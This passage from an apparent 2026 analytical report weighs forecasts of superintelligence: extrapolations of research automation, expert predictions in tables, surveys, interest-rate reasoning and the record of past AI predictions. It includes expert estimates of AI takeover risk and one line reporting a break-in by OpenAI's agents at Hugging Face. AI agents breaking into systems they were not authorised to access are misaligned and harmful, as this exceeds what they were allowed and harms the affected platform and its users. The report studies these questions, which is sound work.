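The automation method extrapolates from Anthropic's own ratings of how much of its research AI performs at each level. By those ratings, Claude "led" under 1% of the research in February 2026 and 26% in August. A straight line through these points reaches 99% in early 2028, and an S-shaped curve reaches it around June 2027. The group's date of late 2027 is therefore reasonable, but the two curves fit equally well and give dates more than half a year apart. A SAR would also have to do more than lead work under supervision, and the last few per cent may well be the hardest to automate.

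Staff estimates of their own productivity give the latest date, mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues think this date may be too late because the method leaves out the extra speed from automation, or too early because people exaggerate how much AI helps them.

The earliest date comes from the group's main model. They ran it with its existing range of parameters and kept only the runs in which AI had sped up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. In those runs, the median date for SAR was February 2027. In the typical run they kept, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026, a strong claim that nobody has directly confirmed.

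When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026, the dates moved later, because the runs that met this condition had slower growth. An increase from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is about 40% over roughly one old-pace year. If the pace kept rising by 40% with each old-pace year, starting at twice the old pace, ten old-pace years would take about 20 months, until the middle of 2028. This extrapolates from two uncertain estimates, but it is a more moderate assumption than a pace that keeps doubling.

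Each member of the group now thinks SAR will probably arrive in 2027. They give Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work, a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member with the shortest timelines, gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

All of this assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". "Probably" may mean only a little over 50%, in which case even a modest chance of a serious slowdown could bring the overall probability of SAR in 2027 below half.

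### Why the earlier model gave less than 4%

In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. This was partly because of how the group estimated AI's usefulness.

The model first forecasts an Automated Coder, meaning AI so good at coding that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give up using AI for code. It originally did this from METR's time horizons. In August the group added methods based on revenue and on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. A simple version of the uplift method is

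U = 1 + (U₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

U is the uplift after t months, U₀ is the uplift today, and d is the number of months it takes the gain above one to double. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of two today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or 21 months from August 2026 to May 2028.

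November was such a surprise because, with the same numbers, the formula gives an uplift of only about 2.5 after three months. By Cotra's reasoning, if software and training compute had each supplied half of earlier progress, a 1.7-fold speed-up overall would need about 2.4 times the software progress, and that would need nearly six times the labour. Either AI was already much more useful in August than the group thought, or it improved extraordinarily quickly in the autumn, or extra labour speeds up progress more than the model assumes.

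The group had reasons for its caution. METR's trials had found that AI sped developers up by only 1.04 to 1.2 times, although METR thought these figures were too low, and Kokotajlo deliberately discounted the much higher numbers from Anthropic's staff. The group had also become more conservative in December 2025, when the AI Futures Project wrote that its new model put full coding automation about three to five years later than its old one, largely because it predicted smaller speed-ups before that point. Others made similar mistakes. Mowshowitz points out that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

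Lifland and colleagues considered both wrong parameters and faults in the model's structure, but reached no firm conclusion about what went wrong. One of their leading explanations concerns coding by AI that falls just short of an Automated Coder. This fits the history, because a model in which coding AI becomes valuable mainly once it can replace people understates the gains from AI that nearly can.

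### Criticisms and replies

Using the old model to produce the February 2027 date is awkward. If that model was right to put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up below 4%, METR's estimate is somewhat suspect. Even if METR was ten times as likely to report such a speed-up when it was real as when it was not, a starting probability of 4% would rise to only about 29%. But if the old model was badly wrong, there is less reason to trust the few runs that happened to match November. The better defence of the group's forecast is that simpler methods that don't use those runs also mostly give 2027.

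The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Several of them use data from Anthropic, and most depend on METR's estimate, staff polls or both. The forecasters also work closely together. Cotra thanks Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on her post, and Kokotajlo partly deferred to Greenblatt when choosing the doubling time for uplift. If METR overestimated the acceleration, several of these dates would move later.

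An older criticism is that the group's results depend on an assumption about the shape of the time-horizon trend. In the model, each doubling of the horizon can be easier than the last, which makes growth faster than exponential. When one user of the December 2025 version changed that setting to ordinary exponential growth, the date for an Automated Coder moved to 2042. Lifland and colleagues accepted in August that people disagree strongly about this assumption and that it leads to vastly different forecasts. Partly for that reason, they added the uplift and revenue methods, and found that all three methods gave similar dates. That is a decent reply, but the model was still wrong about November.

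Naam objects that forecasters should stop building theories now that OpenAI and Google have published data on real work. The slow progress he finds there is a serious problem for forecasts based on time horizons, but less so for the November update, which relies mainly on how fast Anthropic's models are improving. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because the company has published less detail. Anthropic may be accelerating sharply while agents at OpenAI remain unreliable, or agents may be able to speed up research a great deal despite failing at many tasks.

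Simpler models can also give later dates. In February 2026 METR published one by Thomas Kwa, one of its staff, that predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. It came out before most of the evidence of acceleration, so an updated version would probably give an earlier date. But it shows that 2027 was not the obvious answer even at METR, whose data prompted the November forecasts.

Mowshowitz, who agrees with the direction of the update, puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028 even though nobody had slowed down. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, when small differences in how fast progress accelerates can move the date a lot. The worked cases above support this, since the time falls from two and a half years to one if the pace rises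 by 100%, rather than 20%, with each old-pace year.

Outsiders cannot easily narrow that range. One sceptic quoted by Mother Jones said that METR's public report "is missing too much", and Cotra agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. Some of it would be easy to collect. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI agents. They also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The managers would still be guessing, but they decide how the compute is used.

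## What experts, forecasting panels and markets say

Many of the best-known dates for superintelligence are personal judgments by people in or near the AI companies, not the output of a forecasting model. Some of these people make predictions, which name a milestone and a date and can turn out wrong. Others warn, for instance, that governments have only a year to act. A warning like this can be reasonable even if the danger never arrives.

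### Who predicts what

The table shows what prominent people said during 2026. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September. Geoffrey Hinton won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, and Ege Erdil is a researcher there.

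| Person | Milestone | Date | Probability | Condition | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence | Within a year | About 1 in 3 | No slowdown | November |
| Christiano | AI takeover | Within a year | About 10% | None | November |
| Kokotajlo | AI research fully automated | 2027 | Slightly over 50% | No substantial slowdown | November |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | Somewhat under 50% | None stated | November |
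| Erdil | Intelligence explosion from software alone | Within three years | 10% to 20% | None stated | November |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Not given | None stated | November |
| Turner | Superintelligence | A year to 18 months | Not given | None stated | October |
| Altman | Early superintelligence | A couple of years | Not given | Current trajectory | February |
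| Hassabis | AGI | Two to three years | Not given | None stated | Autumn |
| Amodei | "Country of geniuses in a data center" | Within ten years | 90% | None stated | February |
| Hinton | AI more intelligent than people | Three to ten years | Not given | None stated | November |
| Wang | Superintelligence | None ("arriving") | Not given | None stated | November |

Half of these entries include no probability. Among those, Turner's date is the earliest, and it is NDTV's paraphrase of what he said "could" happen. He also put the chance that AI will cause human extinction or derail civilisation at about one in three, but NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm* (2026) reports that he called this an intuitive judgement, not the output of a formal model.

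Amodei is 90% confident that a "country of geniuses", meaning roughly millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, will arrive within ten years. In the same interview, he said it might take only a few years and could even happen in 2026, according to the summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He did not claim 90% confidence in those shorter timelines.

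### Christiano's one in three

Christiano's forecast drew attention partly because he used to expect much slower progress. In Patel's 2023 interview *Paul Christiano*, he gave a 15% chance that AI advanced enough to build a Dyson sphere, a structure around a star that captures its energy, would exist by 2030, and a 40% chance by 2040. In September 2026 he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 15% over three years, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026).

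By 16 November he was more worried. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down, and that the risk of an AI takeover in that year looked "more like 10% than 1%". His September estimate of a 15% risk over three years averages about 5% a year, so his near-term estimate roughly doubled in two months. The comparison is loose, because the November figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate and the September risk may not have been evenly spread.

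His figures are at least consistent with each other. In lectures in Toronto the week before, he had called a takeover something like a coin flip if companies build AI as fast as they can (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). A one-in-three chance of superintelligence multiplied by a one-in-two chance of takeover gives about 17%, which fits his remark to Patel that the risk would be well above 10% if companies went ahead at full speed.

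He changed his mind in the autumn because of AI's results in mathematics and computer science and METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). He argues that the same could happen in machine learning as in mathematics, where he thinks AI produced more advances in October than had been made in the previous decade. But he concedes that machine learning is "messier" and depends more on computing power (BetaKit, 2026, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*).

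Even by Christiano's estimates, superintelligence probably won't arrive within a year. But he thinks the chance is high enough that companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can secure their models against theft.

### Warnings that sound like predictions

After hearing Christiano's lectures, Hinton said on 11 November that he had been telling people AI might become smarter than humans within ten years, whereas Christiano was saying "this stuff might happen in the next 18 months" (Freedom Bunker, *That's Terrifying*, 2026). One social media post claimed that Christiano had convinced Hinton of the shorter timeline, and conclusions like this were widely shared.

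Hinton's claim was weaker than that. In a television interview reported on 15 November, he still gave a timeline of three to ten years, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026). BetaKit quotes Christiano as saying there was "material risk" of a takeover within six to 18 months. Hinton referred to this risk of takeover as "this stuff", which could equally mean AI outsmarting people, and so merged two milestones with different probabilities.

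Hinton's other short dates are about how long governments have to act. In October he said there might be only one or two years left to prepare regulation and safety testing, according to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026). He later gave Congress "maybe a year", Common Dreams reports. Both are compatible with superintelligence in ten years, because laws take a long time to pass and longer to work. He has also suggested that 2026 or 2027 could bring an AI accident on the scale of Chernobyl, such as an attack that cuts off electricity or paralyses the financial system for a week, according to Portfolio's *Vérfagyasztó figyelmeztetés a Nobel-díjas tudóstól* (2026). That is closer to a prediction, but such an attack wouldn't require superintelligence.

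In his post of 22 November, Wang also warns that how humanity acts over the next year will matter greatly, but he doesn't say when superintelligence will exist. He argues that the remaining gaps are no longer in intelligence but in "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation", as quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. According to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he also considers AI research much less intellectually demanding than the Riemann hypothesis, so he expects AI to automate it.

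The weak point is experimentation, which Wang himself lists as a gap, because a cleverer researcher still needs chips and time to run experiments.

### Those who expect it later

Erdil accepts that AI might soon automate a lot of research, but doubts that a software-only singularity would last long enough to produce something like ten years of progress in six months. He told Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, that the evidence so far justifies only a 10% to 20% chance of this in the next three years, and that his median date for full automation is 2040. In the same discussion, Kokotajlo expected AI's need for enormous amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly once AI had automated research.

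Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree less than it may seem. To go from 20% to 50% confidence that Kokotajlo is right, Erdil would need evidence four times as likely if Kokotajlo is right as if he is wrong, or nine times as likely if he started from 10%. Erdil has also made testable predictions for 2027 that are bold for someone on the sceptical side. He expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and AI that can control robots to do simple chores such as folding laundry at about human speed.

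Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who used to lead AI research at Meta, doubts that language models can ever reach human-level intelligence. He argues that a system trained mainly to predict text learns too little about the physical world to plan well. He also argues that errors build up as a model writes. If each word has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making the answer wrong, a 10,000-word answer has only about a 37% chance of being correct. This assumes that the model can't detect and correct its mistakes. The machine-checked proofs of 2026 are evidence that models can, at least where a computer can check each step.

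His argument about the physical world is harder to dismiss, but superintelligence could still come soon if today's designs can't reach it themselves but are good enough at research to find one that can. Hassabis's position shows that doubts about current designs are compatible with short timelines. In February he joined LeCun in questioning whether current architectures could reach AGI, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Only a couple of years away from true superintelligence’*. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026) reports that by the autumn he expected AGI in two to three years, down from three to five.

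Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, argues that they remain unreliable on problems unlike those in their training data, and that AI will need to combine neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning. The big mathematical results partly fit his view, since Lean, a symbolic program, checked them, but they fit less well with the idea that neural networks can't handle new problems.

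At the end of 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, who led the writing of the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. They listed ten tasks, including writing a Pulitzer-quality book and making a Nobel-quality discovery. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000. Marcus comes out ahead on average if he thinks the chance of AI falling short is above 9%, so readers can infer very little from the bet about how sceptical he is. Brundage would need to be at least 91% confident that AI will succeed to expect to come out ahead.

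Patel's forecast drew two objections that also apply to the other forecasts. One came from a reader who used AI at work every day and wrote that he saw nothing like the progress Patel described. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) agreed that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. But he claims that AI that is good at AI research could produce as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and that this would make AI better at all kinds of tasks.

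The second critic, Cindy Wu, argued that AI can only improve a score after somebody has defined it, and that turning a vague goal into a score that models can't cheat is most of the work. Patel replied that good general measures exist, such as how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He also cited a study he had helped with, which examined training methods from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in early training than better architectures did. The data improved mostly through filtering text and generating synthetic text, which machine learning researchers do without help from experts in other fields.

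This answers Wu's point for the first stage of training. It's less convincing for later stages, where a model learns work such as law or management, because the data may have to come from people who can recognize a good result.

### Surveys and forecasting platforms

Surveys combine many people's answers to the same question, so they are less likely to reflect one person's enthusiasm. The main surveys give later dates than most of the individuals above do, but all the responses predate METR's assessment of Anthropic.

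| Panel | Collected | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April to May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April to May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
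| Metaculus users | By July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users | By July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |

In 2023, AI Impacts, a research project, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the results. The survey asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey one year before.

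The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and compares their forecasts with those of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, defines AGI as AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts' median estimate was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. If that happens, they see an even chance of AGI by 2050, which makes the overall chance by that date about 40%. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

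Anyone can forecast on Metaculus. About 1,800 people had answered the first question by 26 July and about 1,900 the second. Users can change their answers at any time, which is an advantage over a survey, and the live figures may well have moved since November. However, the users are volunteers who chose a question about AGI, and many probably follow the same blogs and podcasts.

### How much depends on the definition

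The two AI Impacts dates are 69 years apart, although the milestones are nearly the same. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Respondents thinking about tasks may picture a list of things to automate one by one, while those thinking about occupations may picture a surgeon or a teacher. Whatever the reason, the difference in wording shifted the median by more than the gap between Metaculus and the expert panel.

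The Metaculus questions differ more in substance. The "weakly general" system has to pass a fairly easy Turing test, do well on a language test and a school mathematics exam, and learn an old video game. The general system has to pass a two-hour Turing test with adversarial judges, answer expert questions in many fields, write code and assemble a model car from instructions. Much the same group of forecasters expects the general system about four years later than the weakly general one.

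Different definitions don't fully explain the gaps between these forecasts, because the forecasters also disagree about how fast AI will improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's milestone excludes physical work, while the harder Metaculus question includes the model car, yet Metaculus users give a date about 18 years earlier than the experts. Patel's milestone is about as demanding as the institute's, and he expects it by 2030.

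None of these surveys covers superintelligence as defined here. AI better than nine out of ten professionals would still fall short of that definition, which requires AI far better than the best. Turner expects this harder milestone sooner than the panels expect the easier one, so the gap between them is even wider than it appears.

### What interest rates could reveal

Investors lose money when they are wrong, so market prices might reflect their real beliefs better than interviews do. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed looking at real interest rates, which are interest rates minus inflation. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect what investors know.) They considered AI that either causes economic growth of more than 30% a year or kills everyone.

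Both outcomes make saving less attractive. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, because extra money will be worth less to them then. People who expect to be dead have no reason to save for that date. With fewer savers, borrowers have to offer higher rates. A standard equation puts this as

r = ρ + γg + m

where r is the real interest rate, ρ (rho) is how much people prefer to have things sooner, g is the growth rate of consumption, γ (gamma) is how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, and m is the yearly chance of extinction.

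Suppose ρ is 1%, γ is one and consumption normally grows by 2% a year, so the real rate is about 3%. The table shows the yearly return investors would demand on a ten-year bond if they thought AI might transform the economy. In the growth case, consumption grows by 30% a year from the third year on. In the extinction case, everyone dies before the bond pays out.

| Chance investors give it | Real rate, growth case | Real rate, extinction case |
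|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.9% | 4.1% |
| 1 in 3 | 6.5% | 7.3% |

If investors believed Christiano's one-in-three estimate and expected growth like this to follow, long-term real interest rates should more than double. A 10% chance would add only about one percentage point, which is easy to confuse with the effect of government borrowing or central bank policy. Interest rates can therefore be good evidence that investors aren't confident superintelligence will arrive soon, but they can't show that investors rule it out.

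In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from low long-term real interest rates that markets did not expect either kind of AI within about 30 years. They supported the argument with evidence that real rates tend to be higher when faster growth lies ahead.

Several objections weaken the conclusion. The equation describes an average person, but AI might make a few owners extremely rich and leave most people without work. Workers who fear losing their wages would save more, which pushes rates down. An investor who expects superintelligence can't easily correct the market, because she would have to borrow heavily or bet against long-term bonds for years, and a temporary fall in rates could ruin her before she was proved right. If most investors have never seriously considered superintelligence, prices reflect little information about it. Rates could also overstate expectations of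 superintelligence, since companies borrowing to build data centres could raise them even if nobody expected anything beyond useful software.

A more direct test is to see how interest rates move when AI improves. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines American bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell on average, including those on inflation-protected bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. Yields should have risen if each release had made explosive growth or extinction seem more likely. Investors may have become less worried about extreme outcomes, or the releases may have disappointed them.

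The sample is small, and its last releases came before nearly all the evidence behind the November forecasts. The test would be hard to repeat around 5 November 2026, when METR published its assessment, because the results of the US midterm elections two days earlier could have moved bond prices on their own.

### What insiders know and what they stand to gain

People inside AI companies seem to have been better informed than outsiders about the speed of current progress. Anthropic's staff had been reporting large productivity gains before November, but outside forecasters had heavily discounted these reports. Mowshowitz says people should have expected METR's assessment, since it agreed with employees' reports and existing trends. If he is right, the jump in forecasts in November shows mainly that outsiders had trusted insiders too little.

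Inside knowledge helps much less with predicting whether AI will keep accelerating in 2028 than with judging how fast it is improving now. Erdil works at Google DeepMind and has a median of 2040, although the head of his company expects AGI within three years. Christiano sits on the committee that has the final say on OpenAI's releases, but he speaks as a private citizen and the main evidence he gives is public. He may know more than he can say, but listeners can't tell whether he does and shouldn't assume that any secret evidence supports him.

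A company that seems close to superintelligence can attract investors and staff, but also regulators, so it has reasons both to exaggerate and to play down its progress. Anthropic devoted 94 of the 335 pages in its share prospectus to warnings, including that AI could threaten humanity's existence, according to NDTV. Companies selling shares also list risks to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these admissions may be less damaging to Anthropic than they look. Wang urged the industry to depart from its "default path" without saying that Meta would slow down, as the statistician Will Fithian pointed out in a post quoted by Common Dreams. Sceptics can have interests too. Jensen Huang, who built Nvidia into the leading maker of AI chips, dismissed Hinton's estimate of a 10% risk of extinction as "not grounded on science", according to Freedom Bunker, and chip makers would lose a great deal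 from a pause.

Companies' purchases might reveal more than their leaders' statements. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic has invested more cautiously than Amodei's forecast seems to justify. Amodei reasonably answers that overspending can bankrupt a company growing this fast. If it buys chips for a tenfold rise in demand and demand rises only threefold, it pays for more than three times what it needs. Cautious spending therefore shows that Amodei isn't certain of the timing, but it is compatible with a high probability of rapid progress.

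Former employees such as Turner have less money at stake, but they aren't a random sample. People who think superintelligence is near are more likely to join an AI company, and those who become frightened are more likely to leave and talk to journalists. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 researchers expect superintelligence within two years, and one in ten of them speaks publicly, compared with one in a hundred of the others. The public would hear from ten people who expect it and nine who don't, and might conclude that the field is evenly split.

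The November forecasts also influenced one another. Christiano, Patel and the AI Futures Project all relied on METR's assessment. Hinton repeated Christiano's date, and Patel wrote his essay with help from Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Reporters then treated the statements as a trend. In *‘Sock puppets’*, Field (2026) wrote of "our rapidly collapsing safety timeline" after hearing from Hinton and Christiano, who had spoken at the same event.

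Whether experts rely on the same evidence can make a large difference to a reader's estimate. Take a reader who starts with a 20% estimate that superintelligence is near and hears from three experts, each with evidence that is twice as likely if it is near as if it isn't. Her estimate should rise to 67% if the three pieces of evidence are independent, but only to 33% if all three experts are relying on the same piece.

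## How earlier confident predictions turned out

Researchers have been predicting machines as intelligent as people since the 1950s, and every prediction whose date has passed has been wrong. But in the past five years many forecasters, including some with excellent records, have badly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on particular tests.

### Simon, Minsky and Good

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Later writers usually date the line to 1965, when Simon included it in a book, but Muehlhauser's (2016) study of past forecasts, written for the foundation Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. The quotation is genuine, and the prediction failed whether the deadline was 1980 or 1985.

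Simon's prediction about jobs is less extreme in context than it sounds. He expected people to go on working where they kept the greatest comparative advantage, for example in operating earth-moving equipment, solving unusual problems and serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon had anything like human-level AI in mind. Simon's claim about technology was still wrong, because the machines of 1980 couldn't do most human work at any price.

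In a 1957 talk, Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 30 years after Simon's deadline.

Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, probably never made the prediction most often quoted as his. In the Life magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) quoted him as expecting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and a few months later it would be a genius. Minsky denied the quotation when it appeared and later called it "made up".

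There are good reasons to believe him. Darrach got Alan Turing's first name wrong and described watching the robot Shakey roll down a corridor, search several rooms and push a block off a platform. According to Bert Raphael, one of the robot's builders, the team never demonstrated anything for Darrach because it was changing computer systems throughout his visit. The line shouldn't count as a failed prediction by Minsky. But he did write in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" "within a generation". If a generation is about 30 years, that prediction was wrong.

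I. J. Good, who first described the intelligence explosion, guessed in 1962 that it would happen in 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years, so his estimate had moved from 16 years away to 24. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, said in 1977 that success would take "five to 500 years", a range so wide that almost nothing could prove it wrong.

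These men weren't typical of their profession. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, about 27% expected computers to reach adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. The first two groups were wrong, but the third may still be right. Most early AI researchers published no date, and Muehlhauser suggests that the doubters may have had less reason to publish one.

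### A database of predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the main attempt to study such predictions together. It uses a collection of 257 statements about AI, 95 of which gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each dated prediction to a single year, for instance by taking the midpoint of a range.

Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular jokes about AI forecasters. The first is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. The data didn't support this, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. They found some support for the second, that AI is always about 20 years away. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of 33 non-expert predictions. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They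 concluded that expertise seemed to add nothing.

Their explanation is that people learn to judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right, and someone who predicts human-level AI in 20 years gets no such feedback. This applies much less to forecasts of next year's benchmark scores.

The data behind Armstrong and Sotala's analysis later turned out to have problems. According to *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts removed duplicates, repeated predictions by the same person, entries that seemed to have been collected in a biased way, and survey results that had each been counted as one prediction. It also added some missing predictions, bringing the total to 65. AI Impacts did not repeat the analysis on the corrected data, so it is unclear whether all of Armstrong and Sotala's findings would hold.

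The predictions are also far from independent. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 came from three groups. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 came from a close circle of futurists who met in the 1990s, mostly through mailing lists, and 23 came from interviews Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. The organisation that commissioned the collection had close ties to the same futurists, so its searchers may have missed predictions from elsewhere.

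People who publicly predict when AI will arrive may not represent their colleagues. When AI Impacts compared its collection of public predictions with surveys of similar people, the survey respondents gave dates roughly a decade later. The median prediction in the collection was 30 years ahead, but all six made before 1980 were shorter than that, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. The failed predictions of the 1960s may therefore be better evidence about a few enthusiastic pioneers than about everyone who has predicted AI since.

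More fundamentally, most of the predicted dates haven't arrived. The median year in Armstrong's version was 2030, both before and after the corrections. A prediction made in 2010 for 2030 has the same 20-year horizon as one made in 1960 for 1980, but that similarity can't show that it will also fail.

Armstrong and Sotala made a stronger point when they distinguished steady work, which people can schedule fairly well, from insight, which they can't. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis. They took its age as a hint that a solution wasn't close, but noted that mathematicians seldom predict when such problems will be solved. The probable proof by Levent Alpöge and Claude came 14 years later. If superintelligence needs insights that nobody has had yet, a confident prediction of 2060 is as hard to defend as one of 2027.

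### Recent claims with a due date

Several leaders of AI companies have made predictions short enough to check. The table grades them as of late 2026.

| Claim | Made | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk: AI smarter than any one human | March and April 2024 | End of 2025 | Failed |
| Musk: AGI "within two years" | April 2024 | April 2026 | Failed |
| Musk: AI smarter than any one human | January 2026 | End of 2026 | Not yet due, likely to fail |
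| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | March 2025 | September 2025 | Failed |
| Amodei: AI may write essentially all code | March 2025 | March 2026 | Failed |
| Altman: an internal system he would call AGI | August 2026 | End of 2026 | Not yet due, and he is the judge |

Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, posted in March 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year", according to *Elon Musk: AI will be smarter than humans in 2025* (2024). He added that it would probably be smarter than all humans combined by 2029. The following month he told the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund that his guess was "around the end of next year", as *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) reports. BusinessLIVE (2024) quotes a looser version from the same interview, "probably next year, within two years", which would put the deadline at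 April 2026.

Neither prediction came true by its date. Near the end of 2025, Gizmodo's *Elon Musk predicts AGI by 2026* (2025) noted that Musk had moved his prediction for AGI to 2026. In January he said that AI would "probably" be smarter than any one human by the end of the year. He could now cite AI's results in mathematics, but his claim was about intelligence in general. Even Patel, whose timelines are short, accepts that AI is still worse than people at almost everything.

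Dario Amodei's forecast came much closer. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in a year, but he did not specify whose code he meant. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), an unsigned review and not a strong source, reports that AI generated over 30% of new code at Google and 20% to 30% at Microsoft. It also reports that Amodei later said 70% to 80% of code at Anthropic was AI-assisted. On these numbers, the forecast failed for the industry and narrowly failed at his own company. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of merged code in May 2026. That share may still be below 90%, eight months after the deadline.

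The review bases its verdict partly on the fact that software engineers have not become obsolete, but that is a separate question from how much code AI writes. An engineer can have AI write nearly all of her code and still spend her day deciding what the code should do and finding out why it doesn't work.

Sam Altman's claim is the hardest to grade. In August 2026 he said that OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. OpenAI was using the label within days, as the title of Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) shows. If that slogan counts, the prediction came true almost at once. But the prediction was about what Altman would call AGI, so he could make it true without any change in the technology.

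*Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman had already announced in July that the singularity had arrived. An expert replied that the main event in the news at the time, a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face, didn't prove it. AGI, meaning AI that matches people, is usually expected to come before the singularity, so it is odd to announce the singularity in July and expect AGI by December. Altman seems to use both terms loosely, which makes his dates weak evidence.

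### How *AI 2027* has done so far

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to grade because it includes numbers. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. It estimated a pace for each prediction, where 1 means that events moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. It put the overall pace at about 0.65.

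The errors went in both directions:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

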